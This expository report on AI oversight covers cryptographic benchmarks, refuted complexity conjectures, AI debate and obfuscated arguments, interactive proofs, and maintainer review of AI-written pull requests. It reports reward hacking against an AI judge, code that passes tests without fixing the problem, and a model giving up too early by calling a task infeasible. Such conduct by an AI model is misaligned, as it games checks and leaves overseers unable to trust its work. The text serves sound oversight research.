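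Pandit and colleagues also asked whether checking is easier than solving. They had each of the three models that had written solutions mark its own work. On all but a few problems, the share of steps a model marked accurately was higher than the share it had got right when solving. This makes them optimistic that a checker may not need to be as strong as the best solvers.

The comparison favours checkers more than it appears to. Suppose a solution has ten steps, of which six are right. A checker that approves all ten will agree with the human markers on six, so it scores 60% for checking, the same as the model's score for solving. If it catches one of the four mistakes, it scores 70% and checking appears easier than solving, though it has let three mistakes through. The result shows that the models did better than approving everything, but not that they could be trusted to approve a proof.

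Mistakes by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three models at solving, were the easiest to catch. Claude Sonnet 4 was also poor at finding mistakes in the stronger models' work. There it was in the position of an overseer weaker than the solver, which is the case that matters most for future AI systems.

### Marking a secret code and marking a proof

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AICrypto*, used both kinds of checking in one test of AI models' skill at cryptography. The test includes 150 *capture-the-flag* challenges, in which the solver must break a flawed encryption program to recover a hidden piece of text, the flag. It also has 30 proof problems from university courses. (A further 135 questions are multiple choice.)

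For a capture-the-flag challenge, a program compares the solver's text with the planted flag, so checking is instant and a wrong string never passes. For a proof, experts first wrote a reference answer and a scheme that divided five points among the parts of the argument. Two AI models then each marked every answer three times, and the final score was the average of the six scores.

Preparing the challenges took an estimated 300 expert hours, or two hours each, because the experts had to confirm that each one tested a real weakness and had a working solution. The proofs took 50 hours to set and 40 more for the marking schemes, reference answers and marking of sample answers, or three hours each. Each challenge therefore took only an hour less to prepare than each proof, but any number of new models can now attempt the challenges without more expert time. The AI markers are also cheap to run,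 but somebody has to find out whether they can be trusted.

The experts marked 306 answers themselves, and their marks had a correlation of 0.90 with the AI markers'. This high correlation shows that the two sets of marks rise and fall together, but it would be the same if the AI markers gave every proof one mark too many. It is therefore weak evidence of how often they would accept a wrong proof. The experts can also make mistakes. Wang and colleagues report that some proofs looked right at first glance but had critical flaws that human markers found particularly hard to detect.

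The best model solved 56% of the challenges and earned 85% of the marks for proofs, while human experts solved 81% and earned 94%. A model that nearly recovers a flag gets no marks, but an incomplete proof earns some, so these scores are not enough to conclude that AI was better at proofs than at breaking codes. On one problem, 15 of the 17 models designed a correct encryption scheme, but none gave a complete proof that it was secure.

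### Claims that a problem is hard

An encryption scheme is secure if no fast method can break it. Anyone who finds such a method can run it to show that the scheme is insecure. But nobody has a proof that the schemes in everyday use are secure. The evidence is that many capable people have looked for a fast method and failed.

The Exponential Time Hypothesis shows how much that evidence can be worth. With n variables, a computer can solve 3-SAT by trying all 2^n assignments. The hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, says that clever methods can improve on this only so far: there is some constant c greater than zero such that every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps. Researchers used it to derive the difficulty of many other problems. In October 2026, as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports, OpenAI's model found a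 method whose running time is roughly

2^(C × n × log log n / √(log n)),

where C is a constant. The fraction (log log n) / √(log n) shrinks towards zero as n grows, so for any c, however small, the exponent eventually drops below cn. The hypothesis is therefore false. Its refutation was much easier to check than the hypothesis had ever been. It came with a Lean proof, and two researchers published simpler proofs within days.

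About two years earlier, Gasarch had written down his reasons for believing the hypothesis, and he published the notes unchanged in *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (Computational Complexity, 2026). His main reason was that many people had worked on the problem without success, which he described as worth noting but not mathematical evidence. He gave the same reason for two other beliefs, and both were disproved in the same month. One was about 3SUM, the problem of finding three numbers in a list of n that add up to zero. A well-known method takes about n^2 steps, and researchers thought no method could lower the exponent to a fixed number below 2. Anthropic's method takes n^1.9992 steps. For a billion numbers, that saves under 2% of the steps, even before allowing for the method's overheads.

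The problems remain hard in practice. Szeider calculated that OpenAI's 3-SAT method just tries every assignment unless the input has at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits. Fortnow points out that the results researchers had derived from the hypothesis may still be true, though they need other support. The experts were wrong about the precise claim but close to right about how hard these problems are at any size a computer can hold, and their failed attempts could not have revealed the difference.

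The search for the AES attack shows another weakness in this kind of evidence. Claude found nothing in its first runs and reported that there was nothing easy to find in the world's most studied cipher. After a researcher told it that models don't try because they assume the problem is impossible, it kept going and found the attack within days. On HAWK, one copy of the model dismissed the crucial idea as infeasible before another made it work. People who believe a problem is hopeless may also give up early, and their failures may lead others to give up even sooner.

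Proof can sometimes replace this evidence. VP ≠ VNP is a claim that something is hard, and Lean has checked the proof. In the same month, OpenAI proved that its own method of multiplying large tables of numbers, in which the number of operations grows as n^2.25, is essentially the best possible for arithmetic circuits. Gasarch writes in Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) that he had never considered that someone might prove this. But both theorems limit the solver to adding, multiplying and similar operations. A proof that no ordinary computer can factor quickly would also settle the open question of whether P and NP differ.

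On 5 December 2026 Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always been there. The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public and that the US government's new post-quantum standards were unaffected. They named no algorithm and withheld their methods, so outsiders have no program to run or proof to read. Recovering a secret key chosen by someone else would prove that an attack works, but it would also reveal which algorithm was weak.

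According to the statement, cryptographic systems "earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them". This works only if people hear about the attempts that succeed. When a company has good reason to keep a successful attempt secret, everyone else sees only the failed ones and will think the system is stronger than it is.

The same uncertainty affects known-answer ladders made from cryptographic problems. An experimenter who generates a HAWK-256 key knows the secret half for certain, but the key's difficulty rating of 2^64 steps was based only on the best published attack. In July, that rating fell to 2^38. Someone who had trained a model on easier keys and tested it on this one would have misjudged the jump in difficulty. Experimenters can reduce the problem by reporting measured running times, as Hen did, though these apply only to the program that was timed.

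A ladder of one kind of problem may keep its order even when its ratings change, because longer keys usually remain harder to break than short ones after an attack. A ladder that mixes several kinds is more likely to change order. For example, if one hash counts as one step, finding an input whose hash begins with 50 zero bits would have ranked below HAWK-256 in difficulty before the attack and above it afterwards.

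## Primality arguments and quadratic residues: cryptographic questions that are hard to judge

Claimed factors are easy to check, but for some other cryptographic questions, a solver can answer immediately and the overseer has no quick way to tell whether the answer is right. Researchers came across one such question while studying debates between AI systems.

### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

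Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training two AI systems to argue over a question in short statements, while a person judges which gave the more true and useful information. In one form of debate, the first debater supports its answer with several subclaims and the second picks one to challenge. The first then breaks that subclaim into smaller ones, and they repeat this until the dispute is small enough for the judge to settle. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the example of a dispute over a long computer program, which might narrow to one function, then to one line that calls a library, and finally to which version of the library the company runs. The judge can look that up without reading the program. But this form of debate works only if the honest debater can find the subclaim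 that is wrong.

Barnes and Christiano tried debates on physics problems with human debaters and judges, and reported in *Debate update* (2020) that debaters often couldn't find the flaw in an argument for a false conclusion. An *obfuscated argument* has a flaw that neither debater can feasibly locate, even though both know the conclusion is false.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has publicly factored. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that this number is prime. Every composite number has a prime factor no larger than its square root, so the debater only needs to rule out factors up to that point. It picks a number X in that range and splits its claim into two subclaims, that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and that it has none from X up to the square root. Both debaters know that RSA-2048 is composite, so at least one subclaim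 must be false. But the honest debater has to challenge one without knowing which is false, and it loses if it picks a true one.

If the honest debater could always pick correctly, it could repeat this on smaller and smaller ranges and find a factor after about a thousand choices, so always picking correctly is as hard as factoring the number. If it guesses instead, the debate almost certainly ends on a true claim about a tiny range. The judge checks that claim correctly and gives the win to the wrong side.

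The judge can't distrust every long argument just because the other debater says it must contain a mistake somewhere. The honest debater may also need a long argument, such as a proof that a certain test for primes is reliable, and the dishonest debater can make the same objection to it. Every step the judge checks in the honest argument will be right, but so will nearly every step in the dishonest one.

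This argument would fool few people, because there are fast tests for whether a number is prime. If 8,051 were prime, for example, 2^8,050 would leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 8,051. The remainder is actually 2,274, so 8,051 is composite. The calculation takes about twenty multiplications and doesn't reveal the factors, 83 and 97. An honest debater could explain to the judge that testing for primes is easy and finding factors is hard, so its failure to find the flaw is only weak evidence that there isn't one. Barnes and Christiano use the example to show the form of the problem, and say they don't expect it to cause trouble in practice.

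A debater can produce an argument of the same form without any number theory. To defend a false conclusion F, it picks a statement A that is about as likely to be true as false, then claims both "A" and "if A, then F". If A is true, the second claim is false, and if A is false, the first is. The debater can split each claim again in the same way, and after ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, exactly one of them false.

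Barnes and Christiano believed they could build arguments like this for every physics question they were studying. Honest arguments could be just as unwieldy. They had partly written out two, each of which had about 30 claims with less than half of the argument expanded. The debaters' largest disagreement over a final claim was between roughly 100% and 96%. The judge would often have needed to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater. This evidence is suggestive, and it comes from a small group that had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws.

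### Estimating where the flaw might be

In *prover-estimator debate*, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues first published in 2025, the honest side doesn't have to find the flaw. One AI system, the prover, answers a question and defends the answer. The other, the estimator, only gives probabilities.

1. The prover gives its answer, and the estimator states how likely it thinks the claim in question is to be true.
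2. The prover says whether that probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into a few subclaims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
4. The rules compare the estimator's earlier probability with what its new ones imply. If they differ, the prover gains when it called the direction correctly and loses when it didn't.
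5. The prover chooses a subclaim, and the process repeats from step 2. In the last round, a person's judgment takes the place of the estimator's new probabilities.

The prover also gets a payment at the start, which is larger on average the more the estimator's first probability favours its answer.

Suppose the prover claims that a large composite number is prime, and splits the possible factors into ten ranges, exactly one of which contains a factor. The estimator runs a primality test and gives the main claim a probability of 0%. The test doesn't show which range contains the factor, so the estimator gives each claim of "no factor in this range" a probability of 90%, along with the constraint that exactly one of the ten is false. These answers are consistent, because the number can be prime only if all ten claims are true.

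The prover now has to show that one of the 90% figures is wrong. If the debate ended there and the prover bet that a figure was too low, it would gain 0.1 nine times in ten and lose 0.9 the tenth time, which averages to zero. Splitting every range into ten again turns 90% into 99%, and the average gain is still zero. To profit, the prover would have to know more than the estimator about where the factor is.

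This protects against false arguments, but for an honest prover to win, its argument has to be *stable*, meaning that small chances of error in the subclaims can't add up to a large chance of error in the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure stability with a number ρ (rho). If each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρ × ε.

For example, suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the conclusion is that a majority of sound studies support it. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn this, so ρ is 4. In the argument about ten ranges, one false subclaim is enough, so ρ is 10, and with a hundred ranges it would be 100. An honest prover who used a hundred ranges to defend a prime number would therefore probably lose. The rules provide no way to distinguish true arguments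 of this kind from false ones, so they reject both.

With d rounds of splitting, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two things:

- An honest prover with a stable argument earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, whatever the estimator does, provided it can answer every subclaim correctly.
- For any prover, there is an estimator that holds its average reward to about 1/ρ^(d+1) times the share of questions it answers correctly, using computation comparable to the prover's.

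Together, these results mean that a prover does best by answering correctly, at least on average over many questions. The second result doesn't need stability, so a prover shouldn't win with a wrong answer even if its argument is unstable, though it can lose with a correct one.

The word "comparable" is loose here, because the bound on the estimator's computation includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in each round. For ten subclaims, that factor is about a billion. The proof also shows only that a suitable estimator exists. Its method for building one uses the true answers, which nobody has in the cases that matter, so developers would have to hope that training finds something similar. The theorem was also hard to check. Its first version used a faulty definition of stability, which three researchers who later became co-authors found and corrected.

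*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by some of the same researchers, gives simpler rules. The first debater says which subclaims are true. The second either wins by showing that the argument is too sensitive to mistakes or picks a subclaim at random to check. Suppose the first debater says that two thirds of the papers on a topic support its claim, but fewer than half do. At least a quarter of the papers it counted as support must then be misdescribed, so one random pick has at least a 25% chance of exposing the lie. If the debater had instead said that 50 of 99 papers supported the claim, one mistake could overturn it, and the opponent would have to check all 50. The new rules let the opponent reject that argument as too sensitive.

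If each of five rounds has a ρ of 4, one debate has at least a 1 in 4^5, or 1 in 1,024, chance of catching a lie. About 3,100 debates would catch it 95% of the time. With 99 subclaims in each round, checking every final claim would take about 9.5 billion judgments. Li and colleagues prove that honesty is the best strategy on every individual question under these rules, and that no method that uses human judgment only by asking for verdicts could need far fewer judgments.

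The evidence is mixed on whether AI systems learn to behave as these theorems predict. In Google DeepMind's *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), researchers trained models on mathematics problems with known answers, using another AI model as the judge. When they trained a single model directly on the judge's scores, the scores kept rising, but the model's accuracy soon peaked and then fell. Training through debate reduced this problem. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou ran the first full test of prover-estimator training with language models and reported misaligned incentives, even though they had carefully matched the rewards to the theory.

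All these methods also assume that the person who makes the final judgment is usually right. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) lists this among the conditions a developer would have to defend before relying on debate.

### Squares with a secret key

Unlike primality, some questions about numbers have no known fast test.

When a square number is divided by 77, the remainder is called a *quadratic residue* modulo 77. For example, 57² is 3,249, which is 42 × 77 + 15, so 15 is a quadratic residue. No square leaves a remainder of 6, so 6 is a *non-residue*. (Numbers that share a factor with 77 don't count as either here.)

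Someone who knows that 77 is 7 × 11 can quickly tell whether any number is a quadratic residue modulo 77. A number is a residue modulo 77 exactly when it is a residue modulo both 7 and 11. Apart from multiples of 7 or 11, squares leave a remainder of 1, 2 or 4 when divided by 7, and 1, 3, 4, 5 or 9 when divided by 11.

| Number | Residue modulo 7? | Residue modulo 11? | Jacobi symbol | Residue modulo 77? |
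|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Yes (leaves 1) | Yes (leaves 4) | +1 | Yes |
| 6 | No (leaves 6) | No (leaves 6) | +1 | No |
| 2 | Yes (leaves 2) | No (leaves 2) | −1 | No |

The *Jacobi symbol* in the fourth column is the product of two signs, one for each prime. Each sign is +1 if the number is a residue modulo that prime and −1 if it is not. A computer can work out the product quickly without knowing the primes. If the product is −1, the number is a non-residue. If it is +1, the signs could both be +1 or both be −1. Of the 60 numbers below 77 that share no factor with it, 30 have the symbol −1. The other 30 are evenly split between residues and non-residues, and the symbol doesn't help tell them apart.

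Anyone can find the quadratic residues modulo 77 by squaring every smaller number and looking at the remainders. When the modulus is a 617-digit product of two secret primes, the best known way to tell whether a number is a quadratic residue is to factor the modulus first, as it was when Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1989) wrote *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems*. The primes are therefore a *trapdoor*, secret information that makes an otherwise hard problem easy for whoever holds it.

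An experimenter who chose the primes can mark thousands of answers in seconds, but an overseer without them is much worse off. If the solver says that 15 is a residue, it can offer 57 as a witness, which the overseer can check by squaring it. If the solver says that 6 is not a residue, the overseer has no known quick way to check. The solver could reveal the primes, but then the overseer could also answer every other question about the same modulus. On numbers that pass the Jacobi test, a solver that always said "no" would be right about half the time, and the overseer would have no quick way to identify any of its mistakes.

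Unlike the factoring problems on Hen's ladder, problems of this kind are therefore candidates for testing overseers.

### Checking a "no" by asking questions

Goldwasser and colleagues showed that an overseer can check a "no" without learning the primes. Their method is an *interactive proof*, in which the overseer questions the solver instead of reading a finished witness. Suppose the solver claims that 6 is a non-residue modulo 77. The overseer then does the following:

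1. It picks a random number r that shares no factor with 77, and secretly tosses a coin.
2. For heads, it sends the solver the remainder of r² when divided by 77. For tails, it sends the remainder of 6 × r².
3. The solver says whether the coin came up heads or tails, and the overseer rejects the claim if the solver is wrong.

If r is 10, the overseer sends 23 for heads and 61 for tails. A solver that knows the primes can tell that 23 is a residue and 61 is not, so it answers correctly. This works every time because multiplying a residue by a non-residue always gives a non-residue.

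Now suppose the solver falsely claims that 15 is a non-residue. With the same r, the overseer sends 23 for heads and 37 for tails. But 31² is also 37 modulo 77, so the solver can't tell whether the overseer picked 31 and got heads or picked 10 and got tails. Every residue modulo 77 has four square roots, so the overseer is equally likely to send it for heads or tails. The solver can only guess, with a 50% chance of being right.

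After 20 rounds with fresh random numbers, a cheating solver has at most a one in 1,048,576 chance of getting any given false claim accepted. The overseer knows this limit in advance, and it holds even if the solver has unlimited computing power, as long as the overseer keeps its coin tosses secret.

The method resembles a blind tasting. Someone who says that two drinks taste different can prove it by repeatedly identifying which one is in an unmarked cup. The person pouring can check the answers without being able to taste any difference, because they know which drink they poured.

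In this simple version, a dishonest overseer could skip step 2 and send a number of its own, such as 17, and the solver's reply would reveal whether 17 is a residue. This matters to a solver who wants to keep the primes useful. Goldwasser and colleagues fixed the flaw by making the overseer first show that it had built the number in one of the two permitted ways, without showing which. The full method is *zero-knowledge*, meaning the overseer learns essentially nothing except that the claim is true.

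### Questions without an exact definition

The interactive proof works because the overseer can disguise the number 6 by multiplying it by a random square. The product is still a non-residue and looks like any other that passes the Jacobi test. To check in the same way whether a research plan is unsound, an overseer would have to turn it into a random-looking plan that is exactly as unsound. Nobody knows how to do that, and reviewers may not agree on what "unsound" means.

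Interactive proofs exist for a very large class of problems, including every problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory. But Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, point out that these results need the whole computation to have an exact mathematical description. They don't apply when some steps require a person's judgment, because nobody can write that judgment as a formula. This is one reason researchers turned to debate, in which a second AI system looks for mistakes.

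Keeping information secret also becomes harder. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) proves that no zero-knowledge method works for every computation that relies on outside answers, even if the overseer spends as long on the check as the computation took. In one example, a company wants to prove that its secret drug molecule passes a laboratory test. A partner needs a sample to repeat the test, and can analyse it to identify the molecule. The laboratory could instead sign its results digitally, and the paper also proves that signed answers make zero-knowledge checking possible under standard cryptographic assumptions. The partner would then have to trust the laboratory, since a signature shows who reported a result but not whether it is correct.

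Chen and colleagues show that a single solver can still convince an overseer efficiently if the conclusion would still hold with a small share of the judgments wrong. Suppose a conclusion rests on 1,000 judgments and stays the same unless more than 50 of them are wrong. If the conclusion is false, an overseer who checks 60 judgments at random has about a 95% chance of finding a mistake.

They suggest that many tasks could gain this property through repetition, for instance by asking several people and taking the majority answer. That helps with careless mistakes, but not when a conclusion depends on every part being right, as in their example of a legal contract in which every passage has to be correct. If one of the contract's 1,000 clauses is bad, an overseer who checks 60 at random has a 6% chance of reading it.

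## Code review: passing the tests and deserving to be merged

One bad line can spoil a program, as it can a contract, but programmers can run the program and see what it does. They write *tests*, which feed the program chosen inputs and compare its outputs with the right ones. A computer can run thousands of tests in minutes, and many projects run them automatically on every proposed change, a practice called *continuous integration*. Someone who wants to change a shared program submits a *pull request*, which contains the edits and a description of them. A *maintainer*, one of the people responsible for the project, then decides whether to merge it.

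### What tests check and what reviewers add

Suppose a pull request adds a function that finds the smallest prime factor of a number, or reports that the number is prime. It comes with two tests, which confirm that the function returns 83 for 8,051 and 17 for 1,649. The function tries one divisor after another, but it stops when the divisor's square reaches the number, one step too early. It passes both tests and reports that 49 is prime. A third test, on 49, would expose the mistake, but somebody has to think of it. (A formal proof would cover every number, though only against a specification that somebody had written.)

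A reviewer might spot the mistake by reading the code. They can also ask whether anyone needs the function, whether the next programmer will understand it, and whether the project already has one like it. Running the code doesn't answer those questions. Lamb (2026), in *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026*, describes this problem at Apache DataFusion, an open-source project for querying data. Lamb still sees a lot of AI-written code that works but misses the real problem, meets a need no user has, or treats a symptom rather than its cause.

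One version of a change can be worse than another even when both behave identically. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Claude Opus 4.8 had to send all of a program's warnings through one new function. When a warning ran to several lines, the model sent only the first line through the function and wrote the others directly to the error output. The user sees the same text as if every line had gone through the function, so no test of the program's current output would detect the difference. But if someone later changes the function so that warnings go to a file, only the first line will go there, and the rest will still appear on the screen.

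Tests can also reject good work. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark whose 731 public tasks come from the history of real projects. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Some tests require details that the instructions never mention, so they fail solutions that work. Others check so little that an incomplete solution passes. OpenAI's explanation is that programmers wrote many of these tests to confirm one particular change, not to judge every possible solution. The best models passed 80% of the tasks. If 30% are broken, at least 10% of the tasks are broken ones that a model passed.

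### Four maintainers and 296 AI-written changes

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, compared tests with maintainers' judgment in a study it released in March 2026. The study used SWE-bench Verified, an older benchmark of 500 problems that people had reported in open-source projects. For each problem, the AI system gets the code from before the fix and writes a change, which an automated grader then tests.

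METR recruited four active maintainers: two from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one from the documentation tool Sphinx and one from the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 pull requests on 95 of the problems, written by five AI models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The maintainers worked on GitHub much as usual, without knowing whether a person or an AI system had written each pull request. They accepted it or asked for revisions, and gave their main reason.

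METR also gave the maintainers 47 patches written by human programmers. The projects had originally merged all 47, but the maintainers accepted only 32, or about 68%. To allow for this, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. If the maintainers accepted 34% of a model's changes, its adjusted score would be 50%, meaning it did half as well as the human patches. Every human patch passes the automated grader, so the grader's scores don't change.

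The maintainers' scores were on average 35 percentage points below the grader's before the adjustment and 24 points below after it. METR concludes that maintainers would decline roughly half of the changes that pass the tests, even allowing for noise in their decisions. The gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so we can't tell whether their results reflect the strictness of the project or of the reviewer.

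The maintainers chose among three main reasons for rejecting a change:

- It did not properly fix the problem.
- It broke other code.
- The code was poor, for example because it was long-winded or ignored the project's conventions.

Better tests could in principle have caught the first two. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers found more cases in which it had passed without fixing the problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality.

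These results are weak evidence of what current models can do. Developers have replaced all five models, and METR gave each one a single attempt with no feedback, whereas a human contributor would read the reviewer's comments and try again. METR thinks that better instructions could fix many of the style problems. The coding tasks were also small, with human fixes averaging about 17 changed lines. The maintainers had no continuous integration, although METR told them that the changes had passed tests. They also did not count missing tests against the models, which worked in the models' favour. METR found weak signs that the gap was growing by about 10 points a year, but these mostly disappeared when it counted only models that were leading when they were released.

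### How reliable are the maintainers?

If every patch that a project once merged was good, the maintainers wrongly rejected about a third of the good patches they saw. That estimate is probably too high, because the project's standards may have risen since the merge and the first reviewers may have missed faults in some of the original patches. The maintainers also judged the average human patch to be about 90% of the way to acceptable, so many of the disagreements must have been over minor details. Even so, a maintainer's decision is a much noisier check than a multiplication, and a good answer could fail it.

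The 68% is uncertain because it is based on only 47 patches. The true rate could plausibly be from about 54% to 80%. A raw score of 34% would become an adjusted score of 63% at the low end of that range and 43% at the high end. METR's published margins of error don't include this uncertainty.

Dividing by 68% also corrects only for good changes that maintainers reject, and assumes that they never accept bad ones. If they accepted 10% of bad changes, a raw score of 34% would mean that about 41% of the model's changes were good, not 50%. METR could have measured this false acceptance rate by including changes with planted faults, but it didn't.

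Changes meant to make a program faster offer some evidence, because anyone can time the program afterwards. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 such changes that AI agents had written and projects had merged. Nine produced no significant gain or made the program slower. Nearly half altered the program's behaviour on inputs their tests didn't cover. Most of the tests that came with the changes would also have passed on the old code, so they couldn't show that the changes had any effect. The sample is small and covers only one kind of change, but it shows that maintainers sometimes accept code that fails at its stated purpose.

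Outside a blinded study, a reviewer's opinion of AI also affects the decision. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) asked reviewers how willing they would be to accept, without further explanation, a change that had passed its automated checks. When the change reorganised existing code, 146 people rated the AI-written version lower than the human-written one, and 21 rated it higher. That may be sensible caution, since a human author can usually explain the code. Other rejections are harder to defend. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) found that maintainers closed some pull requests only because they looked AI-generated, and closed a majority without any comment. Merge decisions used to train or score a model therefore partly reflect these attitudes.

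### When reviewers fall behind

A maintainer's judgment also takes time, and AI has made pull requests much quicker to write than to review. DataFusion had about 300 open pull requests in the summer of 2026 and 500 by mid-October. One account submitted twelve in under three hours.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The study covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Output per active developer rose from 21 pull requests a month to 44. By comparing developers with their own earlier output and with colleagues in the same month, the study attributes a rise of about 1.5 times to each developer's own use of AI. The comparison can't show how much of the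 rest came from AI.

The company's number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while its number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so the load per reviewer roughly doubled. Automated review covered most of the difference.

| Share of pull requests with | Early in the study | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| An automated review | 19% | 84% |
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
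| Human approval without comment | 50% | 50% |

Because the total had tripled, the number of pull requests that no human reviewed rose roughly ninefold. The number with a written human comment also rose, by about two thirds, so people reviewed more than before but covered a smaller share of the code.

*Reverts*, in which developers undo a change after merging it, stayed flat as a share of all pull requests and even fell slightly, though one might expect more bad code to get through and lead to more of them. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature.

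Perhaps the company didn't need the reviews it skipped. Even before the change, more than half of human-reviewed pull requests were approved without comment, and some of those approvals were probably a formality. The automated reviewers may have caught the obvious faults, and people may have saved their attention for the risky pull requests.

But reverts can also miss slow damage. Developers revert a change when something visibly breaks soon afterwards and undoing the change is easier than repairing it. The warning function that Claude Opus 4.8 used inconsistently would not cause a revert, because nothing goes wrong until somebody modifies the function, perhaps years later. Even then, that person would probably fix the lines instead of reverting the change. According to He and colleagues, reverts miss defects, incidents and problems with maintainability, and the company's label for AI-written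 changes may favour safer ones. They cite earlier studies in which AI-written code added complexity, and an experiment in which later developers had no more trouble extending code written with AI help than code written without it.

The flat revert rate is good evidence that quality didn't suddenly collapse. But bad design seldom leads to a revert, so the rate is poor evidence about design, which is much of what human reviewers add. Someone could learn more about what the company lost by having experienced developers properly review a random sample of the unreviewed changes and record what share they would have rejected, and why.

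The company gave its developers unlimited AI tools, so results elsewhere may differ. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found that 61% of 33,596 AI-written pull requests on GitHub got no review at all, but that figure depends heavily on which projects they counted. In projects where they could compare AI-written and human-written pull requests, 29% of the AI-written ones and 35% of the human-written ones got no review, and about 30% of each had at least one human reviewer. However, about a quarter of the human comments on AI-written changes were instructions to an AI agent, compared with 2% on human-written changes.

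Studies also disagree about the trend in human review of AI-written changes. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that the share of merged AI-written changes with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, the same as for human-written changes. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI-written changes. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines. Both could be right if people now review more of the changes but less closely. The reviewers in the second study may also have learned when to trust the AI, and approval rates can't distinguish that from carelessness unless we also know which changes were bad.

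### What reviewers now spend their time on

*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) examines how reviewers' work has changed at a large multinational software company. The researchers interviewed 24 developers, most with heavy review loads, and then analysed 2,590 survey responses. Each survey question went to only some respondents. Of the 322 who answered one set of questions, 71% agreed that their reviewing had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as intent and design, and 14% disagreed. More than half said they now spent more effort checking that a change addressed the right problem.

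This is partly good news, since AI tools can remove small faults and free people to think about design. But some interviewees had shifted their attention to design because they no longer had time to read every line. That is risky when the details are wrong in ways that tests don't catch. One interviewee described an AI-written fix that solved the reported problem but would have disrupted how people viewed their mail about 99% of the time, which the team noticed only after merging it. In the survey, 40% said they saw subtly incorrect code more often than before AI-assisted coding, and 26% said less often.

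Most respondents used AI to help with reviewing, and 78% of those asked said it had improved the quality of their reviews. Yet people who used it more did not report less difficulty keeping up with the volume, and those who had used it at all reported slightly more difficulty than those who hadn't. AI could still be saving them time, because people with the longest queues have the most reason to try it. Newman and colleagues would need to give the tool to some reviewers at random to find out. Over half of respondents also said that AI review missed important issues at least half the time, so somebody still had to look for them.

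Respondents most often said it helped when authors reviewed their own changes before asking anyone else to, and next most often when authors explained what they intended. A statement of intent is a little like a witness, because it gives the reviewer something definite to compare the code with. But an AI system can write a plausible statement for a bad change, and the reviewer still has to decide whether the intention was good.

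### Training a better checker

Companies now sell AI reviewers to relieve the bottleneck. Anthropic launched one in November 2026, as Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Ship Takes Aim at the Code Review Bottleneck*. To train such a system, developers need many examples of code with reliable verdicts, and test results are the easiest verdicts to obtain.

Hu and Chong (2026), in *SWE-CRITIX*, used them to train a *verifier*, a model that reads the full record of an AI agent's attempt at a coding problem and judges whether the attempt succeeded. They started with an open model, Qwen3-30B. They had a stronger model compare successful and failed attempts at the same problem and explain the difference, then trained the verifier on about 10,000 of these explanations. Next, they used reinforcement learning on the rest of the roughly 119,000 attempts. The verifier received a reward of +1 when its verdict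 matched the test results and −1 when it didn't.

On 43,445 new attempts, accuracy rose from 57% for the original model to 66% after the first stage and 78% after the second. Two thirds of these attempts had passed their tests, so a verifier that approved everything would also have scored 66%. The original model came close to doing that, correctly identifying only 51 of the 14,704 failed attempts. The first stage removed most of this bias and cut the false acceptance rate to 38%. The second stage lowered it only to 36%. Nearly all of the second stage's gain in accuracy came from approving more of the good attempts, which helps a developer but does little for an overseer worried about bad ones.

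Even a perfect score would mean only that the verifier could predict the test results. Suppose an attempt passes its tests but contains the mistake about 49. If the verifier detects the mistake and marks the attempt as failed, it gets −1, the same as for a careless error. Random errors in the test results would partly cancel out over so many examples, but omissions don't. No test penalizes an attempt for being hard to maintain, so the reward doesn't train the verifier to do so. The analysis it writes before each verdict could mention a design flaw, but the reward depends only on the verdict. Hu and Chong have not yet studied whether the analyses are sound. Running the verifier on the changes that passed METR's grader but were rejected by its maintainers could show whether it had learned anything beyond predicting the tests.

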